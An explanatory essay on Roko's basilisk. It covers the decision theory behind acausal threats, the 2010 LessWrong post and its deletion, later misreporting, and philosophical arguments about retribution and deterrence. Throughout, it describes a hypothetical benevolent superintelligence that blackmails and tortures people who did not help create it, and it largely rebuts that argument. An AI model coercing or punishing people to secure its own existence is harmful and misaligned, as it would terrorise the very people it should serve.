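# Punishment by a future AI of people who did not help it: the living, the dead and the conditions for acausal threats

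## The decision theory behind the scenario

Roko's basilisk is a hypothetical future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help create it. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The name also refers to the argument that such an AI would do this, which a user called Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. According to the argument, people who foresee the punishment will work to create the AI sooner, and this gives the AI a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes, even though it does not yet exist and cannot send them a message.

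The AI in the story is a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. It is also a singleton, a single agent with so much power over the world that no rival can check it. Its goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which means doing what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, proposed CEV.

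Once the AI exists, the people who might have helped it have already done so or failed to, and punishment cannot change that. Any force the argument has must therefore come from prediction. People now predict what the AI would do and act on their predictions, so what it would do has some bearing on what they do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe to explain how an agent's choice can match an accurate prediction of it. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into both, whoever reads 7336 on one display knows what the other shows, though neither calculator affects the other.

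Decision theorists disagree about whether a link of this sort should count when an agent chooses. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference using two averages of utility, U, a number for how good an outcome is. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases in which the agent does a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and changed nothing else except what the act causes. Logical decision theories, a newer family, treat a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running or predicting. The agent then chooses the output that would be best given that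 it will appear everywhere the procedure does.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, set up the boxes and left. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it left that box empty.

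EDT recommends taking one box. People who take one box average $990,000, since 99% of them find the million. People who take both average $11,000, since 99% of them get only $1,000 and the other 1% get $1,001,000.

Under CDT, she should take both boxes, because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now will change that. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

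The logical theories, like EDT, recommend taking only the opaque box, but for a different reason. An accurate predictor must have some model of the person's reasoning, and the model and the person are related in the same way as the two calculators. When an agent who follows one of these theories imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. She therefore compares taking only the opaque box, which is then 99% likely to be full, with taking both, in which case the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty.

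With these sums, the theories conflict once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. Neal (2026) uses this threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* to argue that Newcomb's problem could be staged with present-day methods.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Two-boxers traditionally reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, which is not the rational person's fault. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the choice it foresees, however the person reached it, so anyone can get the money by predictably taking one box. Neal, a statistician who defends CDT, responds to the one-boxers' question with a case in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, based on what most of its members would do. Everyone then finds the same thing in the opaque box, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000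 more than the one-boxers. Yet a person who thinks she is typical still has evidence that the majority chooses as she does, so EDT still seems to recommend one box. Neal thinks that realistic predictors, who would sort people into statistical categories, are similar enough to this case that people facing them should also take both boxes. The exception is a predictor that runs a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts. Even CDT then recommends one box, provided the simulated person cares how the real one fares, because the person choosing cannot tell whether she is real or simulated.

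EDT and the logical theories both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they differ on the smoking lesion problem. In this problem smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading EDT recommends abstaining, because abstaining would be good news about the lesion, though some of its defenders reply that a person who has already noticed her craving learns nothing further from lighting up. CDT recommends smoking, and so does the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision and so does not depend on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares also show the difference between the two problems with a test.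 If, before the predictor makes the forecast, a follower of CDT is offered a binding contract to take one box, she will sign it. She will refuse a contract never to smoke, since it does nothing for her chances of survival. A basilisk would have to depend on the kind of link in the predictor's case, where one party models the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. In one version, the second player is an exact copy of the first and goes through the same reasoning from the same information in a separate room.

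CDT still recommends defecting. Suppose the copy cooperates with probability p. Cooperating is worth 10p dollars, and defecting is worth 15p + (1 − p) = 14p + 1 dollars, which is larger for every p. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1 each.

EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperating is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates ($10) and defecting is excellent evidence that it defects ($1). A logical decision theory also recommends cooperating, because the same procedure produces both moves. That makes the $15 outcome impossible and leaves only $10 each or $1 each.

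Cooperation can be the better choice even when the other player is not a perfect copy. If the other player matches one's own move with probability r, then under evidential decision theory cooperation is worth 10r and defection 15 − 14r, so cooperation is better when r exceeds 62.5%. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match 90% of the time. Neal disagrees when the players are ordinary people who merely resemble each other. Their choices may well be correlated, but only because of shared background causes, such as education, which neither player's choice can affect. Such close matching is less far-fetched for software than it may seem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between similar language models, points out that two AI agents may literally use the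 same module to make their decisions.

CDT gives inconsistent advice to a program that follows it and will soon be copied, then play against its copy. If the program can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends that it become a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may have no reason to perform when the time comes. If the program can rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends no change, because the copy now counts as a separate party. Soares and Fallenstein count this against CDT, but some of its defenders accept the inconsistency over time and see nothing irrational in it.

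### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Roko's argument drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). An agent following TDT chooses as if it were determining its algorithm's output everywhere that algorithm runs or someone predicts it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, adds that the agent picks a whole policy, a rule for what to do on each possible observation, before taking its actual observations into account. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later version that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote up for an academic audience. It describes the choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and they too prefer to apply it to whole policies.

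The updateless idea is the stranger of the two, as a variant of Newcomb's problem shows. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the person, seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. Under both CDT and EDT, someone who sees the million should take everything, but people who reason this way seldom see it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts their average winnings at $11,000, against $990,010 for someone who had bound herself to leave the $1,000. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 without being bound, because she acts as she would have bound herself to act. The basilisk argument depends on an AI that is similarly willing to use resources to carry out a plan after doing so can no longer influence anything.

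MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with two changes. First, the agent selects a policy without conditioning on what she has observed. Second, she counts the logical effects of her policy as well as the physical ones, so she treats a change to her policy as a change to the policy of every copy of her. The two changes affect the theory's verdicts in different ways. "Updateless CDT" here means CDT with only the first change.

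| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Nobody has fully formalised any of the logical theories. The calculators illustrate the main obstacle. To weigh an option it will not take, an agent has to ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. For a deterministic procedure, that is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of this reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, though they regard the difficulty as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. MacDermott and colleagues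 are more pessimistic and say that no one can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent following FDT would find out what it needs to know. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid the problem with a form of EDT in which the agent is uncertain about its own policy and links that uncertainty to its beliefs about similar agents. This reproduces some of FDT's behaviour by ordinary conditioning, but does not supply the account of reasoning that FDT lacks.

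Many philosophers still defend CDT. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 1,071 answered the question on Newcomb's problem and felt familiar enough with it to be counted. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39% accepting or leaning towards two boxes and 31% towards one. The gap is much wider among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. Favouring two boxes means rejecting what the logical theories recommend, though it doesn't quite amount to endorsing CDT. A reader who sides with the majority of these specialists therefore has a reason to doubt that an agent should care about its effect on predictions made in the past.

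### Acausal trade and acausal threats

Cooperation with a copy is the simplest case of acausal trade, which is mutually beneficial cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other. The copy could be in the next room or in another universe, an example from the Alignment Forum post *Acausal Trade*. The traders need not be copies or even want the same things. The LessWrong entry *acausal trade* describes two programs, one that mainly values time as a resource and one that mainly values space. Either might run in an environment rich in the resource it has little use for. If each can work out that the other would return the favour, it makes sense for the time-valuing program, when it has a great deal of space, to use that space for the other program's benefit. It gives up little, and it gains from being the sort of program that does this when the positions are reversed.

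One objection is that either party could cheat after the other has committed. Defenders reply that a good enough predictor would foresee the cheating and would never have cooperated with that partner. The arrangement therefore depends on how good the predictions are. Each agent must also judge how likely it is that a suitable partner exists, which may be the harder task when that partner lies in the future.

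An acausal threat, also known as acausal blackmail or extortion, is the hostile counterpart of acausal trade. It works only because the target predicts what the threatener would do, with no message or other causal influence passing from threatener to target. In the usual illustration, Alice is alive now and Bob is a program that nobody has built yet. Alice is certain that someone will build Bob, and she knows his source code line by line. The code makes Bob produce things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. The reward alone could be an ordinary trade. The arrangement is a threat because Alice also faces a harm that she would never have faced if Bob had been programmed to be indifferent to her.

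Whether the threat works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If Bob follows CDT, the threat is empty. By the time Bob runs, Alice has either paid or not, so Bob would gain nothing by spending resources on punishing her. Alice can see this in Bob's code and keep her money. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, it can treat its choice about punishment as bearing on what Alice predicted, and therefore on whether she paid. This is because Alice, in modelling Bob accurately, in effect has a copy of Bob's program in her head, and the copy does what Bob will do. If Bob's procedure favours punishing, Alice foresees this and seems to have a strong reason to pay, even though Bob doesn't exist when she decides.

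Bob gains from this only if Alice is the sort of person who pays. Roko's argument puts people alive today in Alice's position and the AI in Bob's, but Alice has Bob's exact program, and no living person has the exact program of any future superintelligence.

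## What Roko argued in 2010

Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong on 23 July 2010. The burden fell on people who gave much of their money or time to reducing existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Roko had written about such people the day before, and had mentioned an important figure in the movement whose partner wanted that person to do less for it.

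The cause Roko mainly had in mind was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI hoped to create what Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI, a superintelligence that would preserve human values. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on the sceptics' wiki RationalWiki, Roko was an intern at SIAI, and people there were already discussing something like the punishing AI. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, had already presented acausal blackmail on the site in March 2010 as a consequence of timeless decision theory.

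### The argument step by step

The central passage of the post survives in quotations. In it, Roko supposes a "positive singularity", in which AI rapidly improves until it is superintelligent and has good goals. The resulting AI, he writes, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to the cause. People who expected this punishment would give more, making the good outcome more likely. Roko thought that an AI following CEV might behave this way if it reasoned acausally. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

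1. A benevolent AI wants to exist, and to exist soon, because people whom it could have saved die every day without it.
2. The AI reasons acausally. When it chooses a policy, it takes into account what people predicted about that policy before the AI existed.
3. Some people who could help to create the AI would give more if they expected it to punish them for giving less.
4. Only people who foresee the punishment can respond to it, so they are the best targets.
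5. The AI will make a few people suffer if everyone else gains enough.

Conclusion: a benevolent AI may well punish people who foresaw it and gave less than they could.

The first premise's point about daily deaths comes from the summary in *Roko's basilisk*, which gives a figure of more than 150,000 a day. Roko's central passage mentions only improving the chances of a good singularity. Either benefit would be enough for the argument, and both make the fifth premise easier to believe. If fear of punishment brought the AI forward by a single week, it would save over a million lives, and a strict utilitarian, for whom only total welfare matters, might think this justified the misery of some hundreds of donors. Roko called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

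Roko gave one piece of evidence for the third premise. He expected readers to object that nobody would take such a threat seriously enough to act on it, and replied that one person at SIAI already had nightmares about it. This is weak evidence because it shows that the idea can frighten someone, but the AI would gain only if frightened people gave more money, and Roko reported no donations made out of fear.

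Roko himself pointed out that, under the fourth premise, the AI has even more reason to punish people who have foreseen the threat, including any donor who thinks of giving more to escape punishment. According to the Alignment Forum article on the basilisk, his reason was that people who had thought about the argument would have a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in their heads. That would put them closer to the position of Alice, who knows Bob's program line by line.

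Roko's threat was much narrower than in most retellings, applying to people who already knew about existential risk and could give money. He expected the new world to be "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers", and suggested "the least generous half" as an example. People who were ignoring the problem would live comfortably in the same world. It isn't clear whether he meant the half as a guess about numbers or a rule for choosing victims. Such a rule would be odd, because there is always a less generous half, however much all the donors give.

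Sparing the ignorant is also a problem for the third premise. If the AI punishes only people who know about existential risk, a person who hasn't yet looked into the subject has a reason to avoid it. The AI might get more money from its present supporters but lose supporters it would otherwise have gained. Roko's argument requires the gain to be larger than the loss, and nothing in the central passage supports that.

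Accounts of the post differ on whether the AI would punish the donors themselves or simulations of them. The central passage neither mentions nor requires simulations. It describes current donors in a world after the singularity, and the natural reading is that they have lived to see it. However, *Roko's basilisk* summarises the whole post as saying that the AI would simulate people, first to predict their behaviour and then to punish the simulation in order to influence the original. The same article also says that Roko does not use the argument that "you might be the simulation". These statements are compatible, since an AI could punish a copy of a donor without the donor ever suspecting that he was the copy.

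### The lottery ticket

Roko also suggested that donors could fulfil their side of the acausal bargain cheaply, by firmly committing themselves to give any lottery winnings to AI research and then buying a ticket. The idea relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. On this view, a person who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch, so some version of each donor would become rich and pay. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, Roko answered "sure".

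The scheme looks like a poor way to raise money. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning $100 million. It raises an average of $1 per branch for AI research, half of what the donor would have contributed by giving the $2 directly. The gamble makes sense only if a fortune in one branch can achieve something there that small sums in every branch cannot, which may be why Roko put a billionaire in his title.

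Another problem arises in the branches where the ticket loses, which are nearly all of them. The AI in such a branch has received nothing from the donor, so it would have to spare him because of money that another version of him gave to a different AI. An updateless agent could reason this way, since it evaluates whole policies and not just the results it sees. But it would also consider how little the policy had cost him. Roko's AI demanded every cent a person could spare, and it is hard to see why it would accept the price of a ticket instead.

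### A case against CEV

Roko meant the basilisk as a reason not to help build the AI, although most people who have heard of it know it as a reason to help. One commenter predicted that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to SIAI's gates sooner than they would bring in donations. Roko agreed, and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted SIAI to replace CEV as the goal for a Friendly AI with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

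Both versions start from the claim that if people build an AI that follows CEV, it will punish those who held back. In the popular version, someone is going to build the AI anyway, so it is safer to help. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that would inflict this punishment, because it would be intolerable. The lottery scheme suggests that he took the danger seriously in the meantime, but it was a precaution for individual donors. He advised the AI's designers to change the design.

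Yudkowsky rejected the conditional claim. He held that torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values, so an AI that used them would not be Friendly. This seems right as an objection to the fifth premise, because Roko wrongly treated CEV as utilitarianism. Utilitarianism requires an AI to accept any harm that produces a larger total benefit, but CEV requires this only if better-informed people would accept the harm. It would be surprising if they wanted to torture people who had tried to save them, even the half who gave less.

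Yudkowsky later put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero. He added that if he had expected this of some design, "I would just build a different AI instead", which is what Roko had been recommending. They disagreed about whether CEV would lead to such punishment.

### The replies and the deletion

Other LessWrong users objected at once. According to the Alignment Forum article, they mainly argued that the AI would have no real reason to carry out the punishment once it existed, because torturing people for past decisions would use resources and achieve nothing. Yudkowsky observed in the same discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine a second AI opposed to Roko's.

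In another exchange, a commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko asked why it should be so low, and argued that even a probability that small would be outweighed by the 10^50 future lives at stake. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10^48 lives on average, and multiplying by one in a billion still leaves 10^39. The calculation doesn't show that the AI is at all likely, and it would also work for almost any other story with enough lives in it.

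Some commenters complained instead that Roko had made them more likely targets, because they thought reading the post had this effect. Yudkowsky was angry for a related reason. Zoda (2021), a thesis on the rhetoric of the online far right, dates his reply to 5:34 a.m. on 24 July. After remarking that he didn't usually talk like this, Yudkowsky wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He then told Roko, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. In the earlier example, Bob has nothing to gain from being the kind of program that punishes Alice if she never builds an accurate model of him.

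The rest of the comment was more reassuring. Yudkowsky wrote of an "obvious equilibrium" in which people engage in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. Nobody profits from threatening people who are certain to ignore the threat, though he admitted that he would need a better version of timeless decision theory to prove this formally. He wrote that people could leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a Friendly AI, which would probably also act to cancel out the effects of real blackmail. He said he was banning the post to prevent nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to take the risk knew enough detail to put themselves in danger, and he wasn't sure that he did.

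Yudkowsky believed that people should ignore such a threat and that probably no human could even set one up. Yet he also said the post might increase a superintelligence's motive to do "extremely evil things", and he wrote in capitals. These positions are consistent for someone who thinks that the danger is very unlikely, the theory is unfinished and discussing it brings no benefit. But someone who saw only the capitals and the deletion could reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that he thought Roko was right.

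According to *Roko's basilisk*, the post and the whole discussion were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place. He wrote that the post had done psychological damage to some readers, and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". Roko left the site and deleted the rest of his writing there. When he came back briefly that December, he said he wished he had never encountered the ideas behind the post, and estimated the probability of the harm he feared at about one in 500.

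The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators also removed later comments on the subject, most of which were counterarguments, so worried readers had trouble finding a refutation on LessWrong. In December 2010 one user tried to end the censorship by threatening to slightly increase existential risk for every post the moderators censored, for instance by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was also how he had recommended responding to threats from superintelligences.

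In 2014 Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit. He had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it, immediately posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky had never thought Roko was right about CEV, but he worried that some unknown idea in the large class of similar ones might survive the obvious objections. He regarded all of them as pure information hazards, meaning that they could harm the people who learned them and had no offsetting benefit. He also conceded that yelling at Roko had been foolish and that he should have made it clear that he did not believe the argument.

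Yudkowsky gave this explanation four years after the event, so it deserves some caution, but it fits his original comment fairly well. In that 2010 comment, he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk and urged people to be extremely conservative about such ideas. He did not say that he thought the part about CEV was obviously wrong, and readers had no way of knowing this.

LessWrong's ban completely failed to contain the idea. Outside sites took an interest in the argument because it was forbidden. The Alignment Forum article quotes a typology of information hazards in which the recommended response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

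### How the story changed

The argument got its present name in February 2011, when a user called cousin_it wrote of "Roko's basilisk". Before then, people had mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". The word "basilisk" goes back to a comment under Roko's original post, where another user compared the idea to the basilisk in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it.

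The misreporting began a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor added a passage about the post to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's conduct that he and other leading figures on the site accepted the argument, and assured readers, "Yes they really do believe that." RationalWiki's editors also had trouble following Roko's reasoning, and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme when he was criticising it. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the post on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. In 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate, for a wider audience, that at least some of LessWrong's members held all the beliefs that the basilisk depends on.

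The evidence suggests that LessWrong users did not generally believe in the basilisk. The Alignment Forum article says that users generally rejected the argument from the start and that reports to the contrary cite only the moderation, though its writers belong to the same community and have its reputation to consider. RationalWiki's editors have no such loyalty, and they now concede most of this. Their article *Roko's basilisk* accepts that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, and says that the comments under the original post contain extensive refutations. A minority may still have believed it. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought that "only a few" took it very seriously, and some readers did suffer real distress.

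Roko was describing the benevolent AI that SIAI hoped to build, assuming the project had succeeded. A second common error is to picture a cruel machine that wants revenge or worship. Roko believed he had found a way for even a benevolent superintelligence to do something monstrous. The AI's benevolence is essential to his argument, because nobody needs persuading that it would be bad to create a malicious one.

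Later writers have added to Roko's argument. In Zoda's retelling, the AI resurrects people by simulating their minds, then gives eternal bliss to its richest and most willing supporters and eternal torture to the rest. According to RationalWiki's editors, Roko's post contained no such reward, and a donor could at best escape punishment. Zoda also repeats another writer's description of a "community meltdown" on LessWrong, which is hard to reconcile with a thread full of refutations.

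Copying minds has since become central to the story. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blog post from July, reproduces a version from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which the basilisk threatens to make a perfect copy of a person's mind and torture it for billions of subjective years. The blogger asks why anybody should be frightened by the fate of a computer character with their name, and calls the people who were frightened "True Believers". The question is fair for the version in Chivers's book, but Roko's donors had a more ordinary reason to be afraid, since they expected to be around themselves when the AI existed.

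## Reasons to punish once the deed is done

Punishing a donor who held back cannot change how much he gave. Retellings of the basilisk tend to conflate four motives the AI might have for punishing him anyway. It might think he deserves to suffer (retribution). It might want to influence other people who are watching (deterrence). It might be carrying out a commitment to punish that it made earlier. Or it might follow a policy of punishing because people's predictions of that policy, made before the AI existed, affected how much they gave.

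### Retribution

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), retributivists hold that people who culpably do serious wrong deserve to suffer in proportion to it, and that it is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate authority to make them suffer. They also hold that it is wrong to punish people who don't deserve it, or to punish anyone more than they deserve. In one example, a convicted rapist has become too ill to attack anyone, and a judge could send him to a pleasant tropical island and release footage that convinces the public he is in prison. Many people think this would be unjust, even though it would deter other criminals as well as a real sentence would. For someone who thinks this way, punishment doesn't have to achieve anything, so it doesn't matter that the donor's decision is in the past.

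It is harder to say what the donor did wrong. Most people regard giving to charity as generous and not giving as, at worst, ungenerous. Some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. Tobias Baumann, who researches ways to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that people accept such laws because the average person is better off with them. But someone who walks past a drowning child can see what the child needs, whereas Roko's donors had to judge a speculative project. Roko thought that nobody should build the AI the project was aiming for, and a person who kept his money for that reason may have been right.

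The gravity of a wrong depends mainly on the harm that the wrongdoer inflicted or risked and on how culpable he was, according to *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, a supplement to the encyclopedia entry. A defender of the punishment could point to the harm. If 150,000 people whom the AI could have saved die every day, then about 100 die in each minute of delay, and a donor who would have prevented a minute's delay by giving more begins to look worse than most murderers. But his culpability is slight even if the harm was large, because he killed nobody, had no way of knowing what his money would achieve, and probably gave more to the cause than almost everyone he knew.

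Because retributivists care about culpability, they could explain why Roko's AI would spare people who had never heard of existential risk, but they would have trouble explaining why it matters whether anyone foresaw the punishment. Someone who understood the danger and kept his money is equally guilty whether or not he ever thought of a punishing AI. Roko's argument applies only to the person who did think of it, since only he could have responded to the threat.

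The versions of the story with extreme torture also violate proportionality. The rule of "an eye for an eye" was originally meant to stop people from inflicting more harm than they had suffered. Suppose the donor is responsible for 100 deaths, and each victim lost 40 years, for a total of 4,000 years of life. In the version from Tom Chivers's book, the torture lasts for billions of subjective years, and even one billion is 250,000 times as long as the total loss. The loss would be greater if the AI could have kept those people alive for millennia, but then the donor would be punished for something he could barely have imagined.

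An AI's designers could give it retributive values, though it is hard to see why anyone trying to build a benevolent AI would want it to value suffering for its own sake. It is more plausible that an AI might learn such values from people, because the great majority seem to share the intuition that wrongdoers should suffer even if no other good comes of it. An AI that learned this intuition accurately would also learn its limits. People from very different backgrounds agree surprisingly well about the relative seriousness of physical aggression, theft and fraud, and failing to donate to a research institute does not fall into any of these categories. An AI that learned less accurately could come to want punishment without these limits, but it would then have failed to learn what people value.

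An AI following CEV would go by what people would want if they knew more, and philosophers disagree about whether people would then still want retribution. Critics suspect that the intuition that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is a desire for vengeance left by evolution, and no more trustworthy than tribalism. Some add that nobody has the kind of free will that desert requires, so wrongdoers should get compassion instead. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, a leading retributivist, trusts the intuition partly because he hopes he would feel "guilty unto death" if he had committed a horrible crime. But even Moore accepts that the costs of punishing can outweigh the good when the wrong is minor, so an AI with his values would probably not punish the donors.

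One standard objection to retribution is that we know too little about other people's minds to say what they deserve. This objection would apply less to a superintelligence than to a human judge, because a superintelligence might know exactly why each donor held back. But knowing that much about a donor's fears, family and finances would probably not make his failure look more wicked.

### Deterrence and the people watching

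Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, cannot justify punishment by saying that the offender deserves it. Jeremy Bentham thought all punishment was evil in itself and acceptable only if it could be expected to prevent a greater evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), a consequentialist also has to show that no less burdensome method would achieve the same benefit. Consequentialists usually defend punishment as a way to reduce crime, partly because punishing one thief discourages others.

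This works for theft because there will always be more opportunities to steal, but nobody can help create an AI that already exists. If the AI wants something from people now, such as obedience, it can tell them so and punish those who disobey. If it punished the old donors, onlookers would learn little about how to behave, except that the AI is ruthless and may hold them to demands it never made.

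A reputation for ruthlessness can be useful. Baumann mentions gangsters who gain respect by carrying out their threats and children who gain status by bullying. Carrying out a threat also makes the next one more believable. But it makes other people less willing to cooperate and spoils any later trade with the victim, and Baumann tentatively expects such effects to hurt the threatener in most cases. These benefits and harms matter little to a singleton, because it can already get most of what it wants without other people's cooperation or fear.

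Even an AI that wanted to frighten onlookers would not have to hurt anyone. Onlookers respond to what they believe has happened, as in the case of the rapist on the island, and a superintelligence could presumably fake footage of a punishment better than any judge could. A benevolent AI would prefer the fake because it is less burdensome. It might punish people for real if onlookers could detect the deception, but they would need to be remarkably good at investigating an agent far more capable than themselves.

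Baumann's simplest example has no onlookers. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. (In the earlier example, Alice received the threat.) If Bob pays, she has $11,000. If he refuses, she has $10,000 without pressing the button and $9,500 after pressing it.

Before Bob answers, Alice gains on average from making the threat if he is more than one-third likely to pay, even if she is certain to press the button when he refuses. Once he has refused, pressing the button only loses her $500, unless it influences someone else. If Carol is watching and Alice plans to demand $1,000 from her next, pressing the button is worth the loss only if it raises the chance that Carol pays by more than 50 percentage points.

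Baumann also imagines an AI that needs an internet connection to take over the world. It threatens to kill an engineer if he refuses to connect it but it takes over anyway. Baumann doubts that the AI could make this threat credible, because after taking over it would no longer have a reason to harm him. The basilisk has the same problem, and it also could never speak to the donor before he decided.

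### Whether to carry out a failed threat

Alice wants Bob to believe that she will press the button. If he is good at spotting bluffs, she may have to really intend to press it. Philosophers studied this problem closely during the Cold War, when nuclear powers threatened retaliation that would have served no purpose once deterrence had failed.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) imagines a nation that can reliably deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail because spies or leaks would expose it. But if the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent civilians and might endanger the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the intuitive principle that intending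 to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka thought the principle fails here because the intention has effects of its own, and if it works, it prevents the attack that would lead anyone to act on it.

He then drew a second paradox from the same case. The nation's leaders know that they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If they are both rational and good, they cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, even if the intention would protect their country. To form that intention, they would first have to make themselves less good or less rational.

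*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the problem without an enemy or a moral question. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner confirms your intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You may change your mind once you have the money, but you may not use tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. Most people would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon. Kavka thought you would therefore find it impossible, or extremely difficult, to form the intention, because people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like.

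David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argued that you should drink the toxin. He said it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth timed to release the toxin in the morning, if that would convince the billionaire. Making up your mind to drink is an easier way to get the same million. Kavka's rational person has to get around her own rationality to get the money, and Gauthier took this as a sign that Kavka had misunderstood rationality. The puzzle closely resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and Gauthier's drinker is like the updateless agent who can see the million and still leaves the $1,000.

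Gauthier had defended retaliation in much the same way in 1984. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his argument as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it best serves the nation's ends. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliation must be rational too, even after deterrence has failed. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took a similar position on the ethics, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

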